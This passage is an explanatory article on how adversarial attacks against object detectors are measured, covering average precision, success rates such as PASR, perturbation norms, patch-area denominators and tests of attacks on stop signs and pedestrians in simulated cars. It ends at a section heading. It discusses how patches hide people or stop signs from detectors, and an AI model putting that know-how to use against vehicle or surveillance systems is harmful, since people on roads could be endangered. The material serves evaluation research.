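# Measuring the efficiency of attacks on object detectors: accuracy lost, area altered and visibility

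## How detectors are scored and how perturbations are sized

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that locates and names the objects in an image. Self-driving cars rely on detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and surveillance systems use them to raise an alarm when a person comes into view. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, or to a physical object in front of the camera, that makes the detector miss, mislabel or misplace objects. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) gave an early example, a printed square about 40 by 40 centimetres that keeps the detector YOLOv2 from finding a person who holds it in front of their body.

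Some attacks on object detectors add a square that anyone standing nearby would notice. Others alter every pixel of an image too slightly for a viewer to see. Researchers call both kinds of change perturbations. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes a trade-off that every attacker faces, in which stronger perturbations usually succeed more often but are easier to see. Comparing two attacks therefore requires measuring both the accuracy the detector loses and how visible the change is. Researchers measure each in several ways, and the choice of measure can decide which attack ranks higher.

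### From boxes to correct detections

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box (four numbers, for position, width and height), a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The network's raw output usually contains several overlapping boxes for one object. Most detectors remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains. Among the boxes of one class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Some newer designs skip this step. The default version of YOLO26, a recent member of the same family as YOLOv2, outputs a single box per object and at most 300 per image, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026).

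A tester then compares these boxes with the ground truth, normally boxes drawn by human annotators. The tester measures agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct at the common threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as a false detection and the person counts as missed. Each true box can match only one prediction, so a second box on the same person also counts as a false detection.

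### Average precision, before and after an attack

Suppose a small test set shows four people, and a detector returns five boxes labelled "person". The tester sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four people found so far.

| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
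| A | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.40 | yes | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1.00 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The raw curve zigzags because each false box lowers precision and each correct one raises it again. To remove the zigzags, evaluators usually replace the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that or any higher recall. In the example, the resulting curve is at 1.00 for the first half of the recall range and 0.80 for the second, so AP is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90, or 90 points.

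Now an attack hides the person in box B and makes the detector see somebody on an empty wall, in a new box F.

| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| F | 0.85 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | no | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.60 | yes | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.40 | yes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |

Recall never exceeds 0.75, so the last quarter of the range adds nothing to AP, which is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.55. Most of the loss comes from the missing person, because AP would still be only 0.625 without the false box. The effect of the false box depends on its rank. At a confidence of 0.30, below every correct box, it would not change AP, while at 0.99 it would lower AP to 0.45.

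*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), which proposes a replacement for AP, lists the main differences in how the two best-known benchmarks calculate it. The 2007 challenge of PASCAL VOC, an early collection of annotated photographs, sampled the curve at 11 recall levels, while COCO, a larger and later collection, samples it at 101. This choice hardly matters on the invented example, where the 11-point version gives a fall from 0.91 to 0.55. The IoU threshold matters far more. VOC uses 0.5 alone, while COCO averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If an attack shifted every box sideways by a fifth of its width, as in the example with the IoU of 0.67, a perfect detector would still score 100 under the VOC rule but 40 under the COCO rule, because the shifted boxes pass four of the ten thresholds.

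Papers also differ in how they name these metrics. Most define mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of AP over all classes. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) do so in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, generally at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues use AP for the average over classes at a single threshold and mAP for the average over several thresholds. An "mAP drop" reported for the same attack in two papers can therefore refer to different quantities.

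### The confidence threshold

Confidences affect AP only through their order. In a working system, the operator also sets a confidence threshold, and the system ignores every box below it. A lower threshold catches more people but raises more false alarms. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), who hide people from heat-sensing cameras with cut-outs of insulating material, point out in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* that if an attack lowered all confidences uniformly and left the boxes in place, AP would not drop.

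In the first table, halving all five confidences leaves AP at 0.90, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 goes from finding three of the four people to finding none. AP understates the damage here. If the tester discards all boxes below 0.5 before drawing the curve, the same halving would take AP from 0.69 to zero. Yong and colleagues found this practice in earlier work and think it probably exaggerates the damage. On the full curve, their own attack lowers the AP of the detector YOLOv3 only from 1.00 to 0.91, although it pushes many confidences very low.

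Success rates also depend on a confidence threshold, and on a criterion of success that differs from paper to paper. Yong and colleagues report that, for some earlier infrared attacks, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 can cut the success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Those attacks had reduced the detector's confidence, but not by enough to hide people reliably.

### Absolute and relative drop

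The attack in the two tables lowered AP from 90 to 55, an absolute drop of 35 points and a relative drop of 39% (35/90). Both measures rank attacks in the same order when every attack is tested on the same detector and images. Across detectors, the rankings can differ. For example, a fall from 80 to 40 and a fall from 40 to 20 are both relative drops of 50%, but the first is an absolute drop of 40 points and the second is a drop of 20.

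Published results show how far this can go. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an unusual detector whose units communicate in discrete pulses, and its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042. That is 48.6 points, or 92%. The infrared attack of Yong and colleagues took the AP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, from 100 to about 20.5, which is 79.5 points and also 79.5%. The infrared attack did more damage by the absolute measure and less by the relative one. (The two experiments share neither data nor method, so the comparison only illustrates the arithmetic.)

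The same problem arose earlier in research on ordinary image damage such as noise and bad weather. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) ranks detectors by their average score on damaged images. It also reports that score as a share of the clean score, to separate detectors that cope well with damage from those that were better to begin with. A similar study of aerial photographs, *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023), notes that a detector with a higher score under damage may still have deteriorated faster. For example, a detector that falls from 80 to 50 still scores higher than one that falls from 50 to 40, but it has kept 63% of its clean score while the other has kept 80%.

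The remaining AP and the relative drop in AP suit different purposes. Someone deciding whether a camera is still usable needs the remaining AP. The relative drop is fairer to an attack on a weak detector, which has fewer points to lose, but it becomes erratic when the clean AP is tiny. For example, a fall from 4 points to 1 is a 75% drop. Reporting both the clean AP and the attacked AP lets readers use either measure.

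### When the detector supplies its own ground truth

Many attack papers start from a clean AP of 100%, which no detector reaches on a realistic test. Researchers usually get this figure by treating the detector's output on the unaltered images as ground truth. Thys and colleagues did this with photographs of pedestrians. *DePatch* (2024), a later study of patches against person detectors, also does this, using every clean-image box with a confidence above 0.5. Yong and colleagues instead reached 100% by picking about 120 pedestrians on whom the detector was most confident.

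*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) scores detections on damaged images against those on the clean versions, to isolate the change caused by the damage. People the detector would have missed anyway are therefore not counted as successes for an attack. The absolute and relative drops are also equal, because the clean score is 100.

The drawback is that the score no longer measures how well the detector finds people. If the detector misses a man in the clean image and finds him in the altered one, the tester has to count the correct detection as false. The results also look more dramatic than those of papers that use the annotations. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), the clean AP for people ranges from 62.7 to 82.2 depending on the detector, so even an attack that hid every person could not lower it by 90 points. If anything, selecting the most confident detections makes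 the results look less dramatic, because those people are presumably the hardest to hide.

Whichever ground truth is used, some of the drop in a detector's score may come from the patch covering part of the body rather than from its pattern. Thys and colleagues checked this with squares of random noise. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, the detector still found 87% of the people behind a noise square and 26% of those behind the best adversarial patch. Covering alone therefore accounts for about 13 of the 74 percentage points of lost recall.

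### What can go wrong in the output

Winter and colleagues sort attacks by their outcome. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss an object, as with box B above. A fabrication attack makes it report objects that do not exist, as with box F. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place but changes the class. Attacks with random output aim to cause any error. A few attacks have more specific aims, such as shifting the boxes or creating so many false ones that non-maximum suppression takes much longer than usual.

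These outcomes affect AP unequally. A mislabelled person counts twice in the mAP, as a missed person and as a false detection in another class. Thys and colleagues caused such mislabelling by accident when they trained a patch to lower the "person" score and got one that looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Fabricated boxes may barely lower AP if their confidence is low. A delay does not affect AP, though for a car it could be the most dangerous of these outcomes.

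Researchers often report other figures alongside the AP drop. Guo and colleagues list the fall in correct detections, the rise in false ones and the share of objects that disappear. For fabrication attacks, a detection can count as a success for the attacker. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings, counts the patches on which the detector reports an object. The detector's box must overlap the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10 and be no more than twice its size, so that detecting a bench behind the patch doesn't count as a success.

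### Measuring the change in pixels

Attackers usually limit their changes in one of two ways. A patch attack confines the perturbation to one region, or sometimes a few, but can change the pixels there by any amount. The patch is usually visible, and an attacker can often print it. A whole-image attack can change every pixel, but only slightly, and the attacker needs access to the digital image before it reaches the detector. For whole-image attacks, researchers normally state a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which limits how far the pixel values may move.

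The standard measures of size are the Lp norms. For a perturbation δ with one value δᵢ per pixel:

- L0 is the number of pixels with δᵢ ≠ 0.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of all δᵢ².
- L∞ is the largest |δᵢ|.

For example, a grey image might have four pixels, each with a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. One attacker brightens a single pixel by 40. Another brightens two pixels by 20 and darkens the other two by 20.

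| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, +40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| +20, −20, +20, −20 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

The single bright pixel is the smaller perturbation by L0 and the larger by L∞, while the two are the same size by L2. The norms disagree more at realistic image sizes. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a patch of 60 by 60 that changes each of its pixels by 100 levels has an L0 of 3,600, an L2 of 6,000 and an L∞ of 100. A perturbation of 2 levels across the whole image has an L0 of 307,200, an L2 of about 1,109 and an L∞ of 2. The patch is therefore about 85 times smaller by L0 and 50 times larger by L∞. L0 suits patches, where it equals the area in pixels, and L∞ suits whole-image attacks, but no single norm compares the two satisfactorily.

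Authors usually write the perturbation budget, ε, as a fraction of 255, so the strongest L∞ setting of Kang and Baek, 8/255, lets each pixel change by up to 8 levels. Winter and colleagues found that ε does not always stand for the same limit, even within one family of attacks. In a 2023 attack it limits the total change in the finished image, whereas in a 2022 attack it limits only the change at each optimisation step, and these changes can add up. A third attack, with ε set to 5, produced images with an L∞ change of 7. Measuring the change in the finished images avoids this confusion.

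None of the three norms measures how visible a perturbation is to people. All three would stay the same if the altered pixels moved from dense foliage, where nobody would spot them, to a clear sky. Winter and colleagues doubt in particular that L∞ reflects the sensitivity of the human eye, and they turn to learned distances such as LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network's features.

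### Area as a share of what?

The most common measure of a patch's size is the altered fraction, which is the patch's area divided by a larger area that varies between papers. Suppose the 60 by 60 patch is on a person whose box measures 100 by 200 pixels in the 640 by 480 image, and the person's outline fills 60% of the box.

| Denominator | Pixels | Altered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 307,200 | 1.2% |
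| Bounding box | 20,000 | 18% |
| Object | 12,000 | 30% |

The last figure assumes that the whole patch lies on the person. If the person moves twice as far from the camera, the patch and the box both shrink to half their width and height in the image. The patch's share of the image drops to 0.3%, but the other two shares stay the same. The share of the image therefore depends on the person's distance from the camera as much as on the patch.

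The share of the image is still a natural unit for a defence that is meant to promise protection against any patch up to a given size. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a defence of this type, assumes a patch of 1% of the image. In the COCO test images, 47.2% of objects are smaller than that, compared with 9.7% in VOC. The patch can cover such an object completely, and then no defence could find it. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) also measures patches as a share of the image and uses patches of 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78%.

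Studies of person detectors more often scale the patch to the bounding box, and the scaling rule determines whether the patch covers a larger or smaller share of the box when a person crouches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) makes the patch half as long as the shorter side of the box. A square patch then covers 12.5% of the 100 by 200 box, but 25% of a crouching person's box if that measures 100 by 100. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) multiplies the diagonal of the box by a constant. The constant that gives 18% on the tall box gives 14.4% on the square one. Yong and colleagues let their cut-out extend over 60% of the box's width and height, or 36% of its area, but the finished shape is irregular and on average fills only 11.67%.

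Dividing the altered area by the object's area gives the measure closest to what a bystander would notice, but it takes the most work because somebody has to trace the object's outline or measure its surface. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) tests patches shown on a screen mounted on a car and compares the screen's area with that of the back of the car. The 28-inch screen covers 15% of the back, and the paper states that a higher ratio is a drawback because people would notice the screen more easily.

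Percentages with different denominators can make the smaller patch look larger. A cut-out covering 11.67% of the example box has about 2,300 pixels, while the 100 by 100 pixel patch, whose figure is 5.78%, has more than four times as many. The choice of denominator also changes any ratio of effect to size. If the 60 by 60 patch lowered AP by 35 points, the drop would be about 30 points per percent of the image, 1.9 points per percent of the box, or 1.2 points per percent of the person.

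## When average precision falls but the person is still detected

A ratio of effect to size is only as reliable as its measure of effect, which is usually a drop in AP. Many papers treat a low mAP as proof that the detector no longer detects people. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for example, uses mAP as its main indicator and reports that one patch cut it to 6.95% on a set of pedestrian photographs. But AP also falls when the detector still finds the person and draws a badly fitting box. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that such cases make patches look more dangerous to pedestrians than they are.

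### Partial boxes

In one case that Cao and colleagues describe, the detector splits a person into several boxes. Suppose the true box is again 100 pixels wide and 200 high. One predicted box might surround the head and shoulders (100 by 60 pixels, an IoU of 0.30) and another the legs (100 by 80, an IoU of 0.40). In the other case, a single box covers only part of the person, such as the top 90 pixels, for an IoU of 0.45. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the tester has to count the person as missed in both cases and every partial box as a false detection.

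AP can therefore fall further than if the detector had missed the person entirely. In the invented test set of four people, AP was 90 before any attack. The next table shows the result if an attack affects only the person in box B and the partial boxes have confidences between 0.80 and 0.85.

| What the detector outputs for person B | AP | AP drop |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| One partial box | 55 | 35 |
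| Two partial boxes | 50 | 40 |

Cao and colleagues use the attack success rate (ASR) for comparison. It is the share of people who no longer have a correct box, and it is 25% in all three rows. The ASR ignores the extra boxes, but it also fails to distinguish a person the detector misses from one it frames badly.

Attackers usually train patches to lower the detector's confidence, and partial boxes are a likely side effect. Normally the box that fits best also has the highest confidence, and non-maximum suppression removes the worse-fitting boxes around it. If a patch pushes the best box below the confidence threshold, a worse-fitting one with moderate confidence can survive. Cao and colleagues trained a patch only to reduce the overlap (IoU). The IoU fell to about 0.6, but the patch did not hide anyone in any image because the confidence stayed too high. Their own attack, P³A, lowers the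 product of confidence and overlap, but it still sometimes leaves one box on the head and another over the patch and the lower body.

AP can also fall sharply because of false boxes elsewhere in the image. In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) attacked Faster R-CNN with patches in driving-simulator scenes. The mAP fell from 44.67% to 19.33%. The share of objects the detector missed hardly changed, from 43.72% to 44.89%, but the number of false boxes per image rose from 0.81 to 7.2.

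### The Practical Attack Success Rate

Cao and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR). The tester first keeps only the images in which the detector finds at least one person before the attack, then pastes the patch onto every person. For each true box g, each predicted box d and each of the T remaining images x:

- A(g) = 1 if IoU(g, d) = 0 for every d, and 0 otherwise.
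- S(x) = 1 if A(g) = 1 for at least one person in the image, and 0 otherwise.
- PASR = (S(x₁) + … + S(x_T)) / T.

A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps their true box, and an image counts as a success if it contains at least one hidden person. If the four people in the example are each in a separate image, PASR is 25% when person B vanishes and zero when a partial box remains.

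A patch can rank near the top on one metric and near the bottom on another. Cao and colleagues compared 14 adversarial patches and a square of random noise. The table gives some of their results on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets, with each patch's rank among the 15 in brackets. The attacker had trained these adversarial patches on another detector, YOLOv2.

| Patch | Remaining mAP | ASR | PASR |
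|---|---|---|---|
| P³A | 27.0 (1) | 52.6% (1) | 47.5% (1) |
| T-SEA | 53.4 (2) | 32.4% (5) | 26.0% (14) |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 62.9 (3) | 36.5% (2) | 44.9% (2) |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 74.7 (14) | 24.4% (14) | 31.6% (13) |
| Random noise | 82.5 (15) | 17.0% (15) | 23.1% (15) |

T-SEA, a 2023 method for making patches that work on unfamiliar detectors, lowers mAP by 29 points more than random noise does, but its PASR is only 3 points higher than that of noise. On YOLOv3, it ranks second by both mAP and ASR but tenth by PASR. The other patches change rank much less. On Faster R-CNN, none of them moves more than four ranks between mAP and PASR.

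P³A leads this table under all three metrics. The same researchers devised P³A and PASR, but P³A does not have the highest PASR in every test. With patches trained on YOLOv3 and tested on everyday photographs from COCO, P³A reduces average mAP across seven detectors to 24.3, compared with 47.8 for T-SEA. Yet T-SEA has the higher PASR, at 38.9% compared with 31.6% for P³A.

### Crowds and neighbours

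PASR counts images, so it depends on how many people each image shows. If a patch has a 10% chance of hiding each person, it succeeds in 10% of images that show one person. With five people and independent chances, it hides at least one person, and so succeeds, in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of images. The same patch would score higher on busy streets than on quiet ones.

Random noise reaches a PASR of 16% to 23%, which exceeds its ASR on seven of the eight detectors. For any one person, PASR's rule is stricter than ASR's, since a person with no overlapping box also has no correct one. Only the counting by image can therefore explain the higher PASR.

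Cao and colleagues reply that PASR is meant to measure whether an image contains a danger, not success per person, and that one overlooked pedestrian is enough. That is reasonable for a single scene, but it can reverse the ranking of two attacks. If every image shows five people, an attack that hides one person in each image scores 100%, while an attack that hides all five in half of the images scores 50%, although it hides two and a half times as many people.

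Crowds can also make PASR too low. Suppose two people stand side by side, and their boxes, each 100 by 200 pixels, share a strip 10 pixels wide. The patch hides the person on the left, but the detector still finds the one on the right. The detected person's box has an IoU of 2,000/38,000, or 0.05, with the hidden person's true box, so PASR does not count the hidden person as vanished. The formula also does not require the overlapping box to be labelled "person", so, taken literally, a box around a parked car behind the hidden person would cancel the success too. Counting people instead of images, and matching each predicted box to at most one person, would solve most of these problems.

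Another option is to report partial detections separately. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* did this in 2019 for printed posters. It counted an attack as a success if the person had no box, a partial success if a box covered less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) found mAP insufficient for shops with automated checkouts. They added the share of products that disappear and a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much of the original box is lost. In their tests on snacks, one patch scored 0.91 on both measures against YOLOv5. Against Faster R-CNN, a patch of the same type scored 0.74 for disappearance but 0.40 for lost box, so many of the snacks counted as gone probably still had a box, perhaps with the wrong label.

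### What counts as a success

PASR joins a long list of success rates that share a name and little else. Winter and colleagues note that each paper adapts "success" to its own type of attack, which in their view makes direct comparison between papers impossible. (Their own benchmark scores errors of location and class separately, with metrics called APloc and CSR.)

One difference between papers is the IoU threshold they use to judge an attack. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023), the attacker picks one object in each image and tries to change its label, and succeeds if the detector reports the new label there with an IoU above 0.3. *Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection* (2021) tests a vanishing attack on people and counts a person as detected if a box has an IoU and a confidence both above 0.5.

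Raising the IoU threshold makes mislabelling look harder and vanishing look easier. A box with the attacker's label and an IoU of 0.4 counts as a success for the mislabelling attack, but would be a failure at a threshold of 0.5. A "person" box with an IoU of 0.4 counts as a success for the vanishing attack, but would be a failure at a threshold of 0.3.

Papers also differ in what they count. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) counts objects, dividing the number of detections lost by the number of detections on the clean images. It also gives separate rates for small, medium and large objects. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) counts images, and treats an image as a success only if the detector gets every object in it wrong. The earlier example of an attack that hides one of five people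 in every image, without affecting the others, has a success rate of 20% by object, 100% under PASR and zero under the rule that every object must be wrong.

Some definitions contain further conditions:

- *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) counts an image only if the patches on it also stay below a set total area, so its success rate already includes a cost.
- ShiftAttack, a 2024 attack that displaces boxes, succeeds on an object only if the correct box is gone and a misplaced box with the same label remains, according to Winter and colleagues. A person who vanishes completely is therefore a failure for ShiftAttack and a success under PASR.
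- *Segment and Complete* (2021) takes its rule for fabricated objects from *APRICOT*, including the IoU threshold of 0.10, and counts only boxes with the attacker's chosen class and a confidence above 0.30.

The threshold is so low because patches sometimes produce many small, overlapping boxes. *APRICOT* treats these boxes as a threat, whereas Cao and colleagues treat small boxes on a pedestrian as harmless. The two views are compatible because a small box on a patch is a false detection, but one on a pedestrian still marks part of a real person.

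*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of defences, uses both average precision (AP) and attack success rate (ASR) as its core metrics. Reporting both helps readers see whether they agree, provided the definition of success appears next to the ASR.

### When the number of boxes holds up

Counting boxes is another way to check what a fall in mAP means. If people have vanished, the detector should output fewer boxes. Kang and Baek turn this check into a number, the Quality Corruption Index (QCI), which subtracts the relative loss of detections from the relative loss of mAP:

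QCI = 100 × (1 − attacked mAP / clean mAP) − DRR

The detection rate reduction (DRR) is the percentage by which the number of boxes falls. A QCI near zero means that accuracy and the number of boxes fell by about the same percentage. A positive value means that accuracy fell by more, so many of the remaining boxes are wrong. A negative value means that the number of boxes fell by more. In the example with person B, QCI is about +11 if the person vanishes, +39 if one partial box remains and +64 if two do.

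Kang and Baek measured QCI on four spiking (pulse-based) detectors and on conventional detectors for comparison. The attack altered the whole image in ten small steps.

| Detector | Type | ε (out of 255) | Boxes lost | mAP lost | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | spiking | 2 | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | spiking | 4 | 72.2% | 81.0% | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | spiking | 8 | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
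| SpikeYOLO | spiking | 8 | 85.6% | 91.1% | +5.5 |
| SpikingYOLOX | spiking | 4 | 99.2% | 96.8% | −2.4 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | conventional | 8 | 99.6% | 95.9% | −3.7 |

At the largest budget, EMS-YOLO kept 71% of its boxes but lost nearly all of its accuracy. An operator who relied on the number of detections to notice an attack would have had little warning. YOLOv3-tiny, whose output stage design EMS-YOLO uses, lost almost every box under the same attack.

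The evidence for this type of failure is narrow, because only one of the four spiking detectors showed it clearly and a better optimised attack nearly removed it. QCI on EMS-YOLO fell to +5.6 when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of ten, and to +0.4 with a stronger optimiser, because the detector then lost 89% of its boxes. But the effect persisted when the attacker's objective changed (QCI +18.9) and when the budget switched from L∞ to L2 (+34.4).

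QCI also doesn't measure where the remaining boxes are. In one image that Kang and Baek show, EMS-YOLO outputs five boxes both before and after the attack, but all five have moved to places with no object. The detector misses every real object, so the fall in AP reflects a serious failure. Partial boxes on a pedestrian also give a positive QCI, even though the person is still detected. Telling these situations apart requires a measure of overlap such as PASR.

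A negative QCI can be misleading too, because its two terms use different confidence thresholds. Kang and Baek count boxes above a confidence of 0.25, but calculate mAP from nearly all boxes, down to 0.001. Halving the five confidences in the invented test set would leave AP unchanged, but the last box would fall below 0.25 and no longer be counted. QCI would then be −20 although no box had moved.

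### Would the car stop?

The case for PASR rests on the assumption that a car would slow down or stop for a partial box. Cao and colleagues reason that such a box still covers a recognisable part of a person, such as the upper body, and that even a weak cue would make the system respond cautiously. With no overlapping box, the system may have no indication that anyone is there.

They also appeal to regulation, quoting the US safety standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, as requiring a 100% pass rate. The quotation comes from the website of a company that makes test equipment. For similar rules from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and the United Nations, they cite only the organisations' home pages. Even if the rules are as strict as claimed, they support only half of PASR, because they justify counting a single missed pedestrian as a failure but don't show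 that a car brakes for a partial box.

Cao and colleagues did not connect their detectors to a braking system, and the assumption is open to doubt. If the car estimates distance from a box's height or the position of its lower edge, a box around only the upper body could make a pedestrian seem further away. False boxes can also matter, because a car may brake for something that is not there. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), which attacks the software that draws road boundaries for a car, measures such stops with a false-stop rate that includes every planned route ending more than 5 metres too early. PASR ignores false boxes, while AP at least takes them into account.

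Neither metric includes the distance to the person or the speed of the car. *EPSM* (2025), a proposal for measuring the safety of a car's perception, describes an earlier metric that includes speed and type of object, but attack papers rarely use anything similar.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much these factors matter. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then applied the same miss rates to a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. Across five combinations of attack and detector, the attacks' overall success rate ranged from 5% to 71%. The car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

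The misses came mostly at distances where they did no harm. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the tracker also drops an object only after six misses in a row. If a detector misses each frame independently, the probability that it misses all of any given six frames is 5% at a miss rate of 60%, and 53% at a miss rate of 90%.

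Harm can therefore rise much faster than the success rate. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter, the overall success rate on YOLOv2 rose from 71% to 88%, but the car went from never running the stop sign at 25 miles per hour to running it every time. A redesigned attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign every time at 35 miles per hour, even though its success rate was only 62%.

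The same group simulated a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt with the original pattern. With YOLOv3, the car hit the pedestrian in none of the ten runs at 25 miles per hour, in five at 30 and in eight at 35. The shirt, the detector and the miss rate at each distance were the same at all three speeds.

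## Average precision as a patch grows larger or more opaque

The designer of a patch chooses its size and, in some attacks, its transparency, so a single AP value describes only one version of an attack. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) varied both in *The Translucent Patch*. Their patch is a small transparent sticker for the lens of a car's camera, meant to make the detector miss every stop sign but still find everything else.

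### How the lens sticker works

The sticker carries several blurry coloured ovals. Because it sits on the lens, each oval tints the same part of every image, whatever is in view. A pixel under an oval becomes a mixture of the scene and the oval's colour:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × oval's value

The opacity α runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). At an α of 0.4, an oval of brightness 50 changes a pixel of brightness 200 to 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. A single oval at that opacity can change a pixel by at most 0.4 × 255 = 102 levels. The peak opacity therefore limits the perturbation's L∞, while L0 depends on the number and size of the ovals.

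Each oval fades towards its edge. Its opacity is 97% of the peak halfway out and 10% at the edge. The average over a round oval is 74% of the peak, so an oval with a peak opacity of 0.4 has an average opacity of about 0.3.

Zolfi and colleagues set the number of ovals and the peak opacity by hand. An optimiser then chooses each oval's position, radius, slant and colour by minimising a weighted sum of four terms:

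- the detector's confidence in stop signs (weight 0.74)
- the overlap between predicted and true stop-sign boxes (0.15)
- the change in confidence for other classes (0.10)
- the distance of the colours from those a printer can produce (0.01)

In a 640 by 480 pixel image, the largest permitted radius is 60 pixels, so one round oval can cover up to 3.7% of the image and eight can cover up to 29%. The altered share may be much lower, because the optimiser can make the ovals smaller and they can overlap. The number of ovals is therefore only a rough measure of how much of the image is altered.

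### Stop signs and collateral damage

Zolfi and colleagues tested YOLOv5 on about 500 images from American driving videos that contained stop signs. They blended the ovals into the images digitally.

| Ovals | Peak opacity | Stop-sign AP | AP of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 95.17 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 91.15 | 95.44 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 77.45 | 91.72 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 65.01 | 83.23 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 52.70 | 82.69 |
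| 10 | 0.4 | 53.11 | 77.65 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 47.90 | 72.49 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 93.85 | 98.26 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 70.13 | 88.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 51.75 | 81.93 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 38.61 | 78.76 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 36.55 | 70.45 |

In the main result, a sticker with eight ovals and a peak opacity of 0.4 lowers AP by 42.5 points for stop signs and by 17.3 points for the other classes, such as people, cars and traffic lights. The two drops are not quite comparable, because YOLOv5 itself generated the labels for the other classes but not for the stop signs.

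The weakest stickers, with three ovals, lower average precision slightly more for the other classes (4.6 points) than for stop signs (4.0 points). The attack becomes less selective again with the strongest stickers. Raising the peak opacity from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers average precision by only another 2.1 points for stop signs, but by another 8.3 points for the other classes.

The table also shows that making the ovals more opaque harms detection of other classes less than adding more ovals does. Eight ovals at an opacity of 0.7 lead to a lower stop-sign AP than fifteen at 0.4, and the AP for the other classes is 6 points higher. More opaque ovals are presumably easier for a person to notice, though. Zolfi and colleagues acknowledge that the sticker becomes perceptible at some opacity, but AP cannot be used to identify that opacity.

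The sticker also works on detectors that the optimiser never used. On Faster R-CNN, AP fell from 94.31 to 54.53 for stop signs and from 78.31 to 70.36 for the other classes.

### What one point on the curve leaves out

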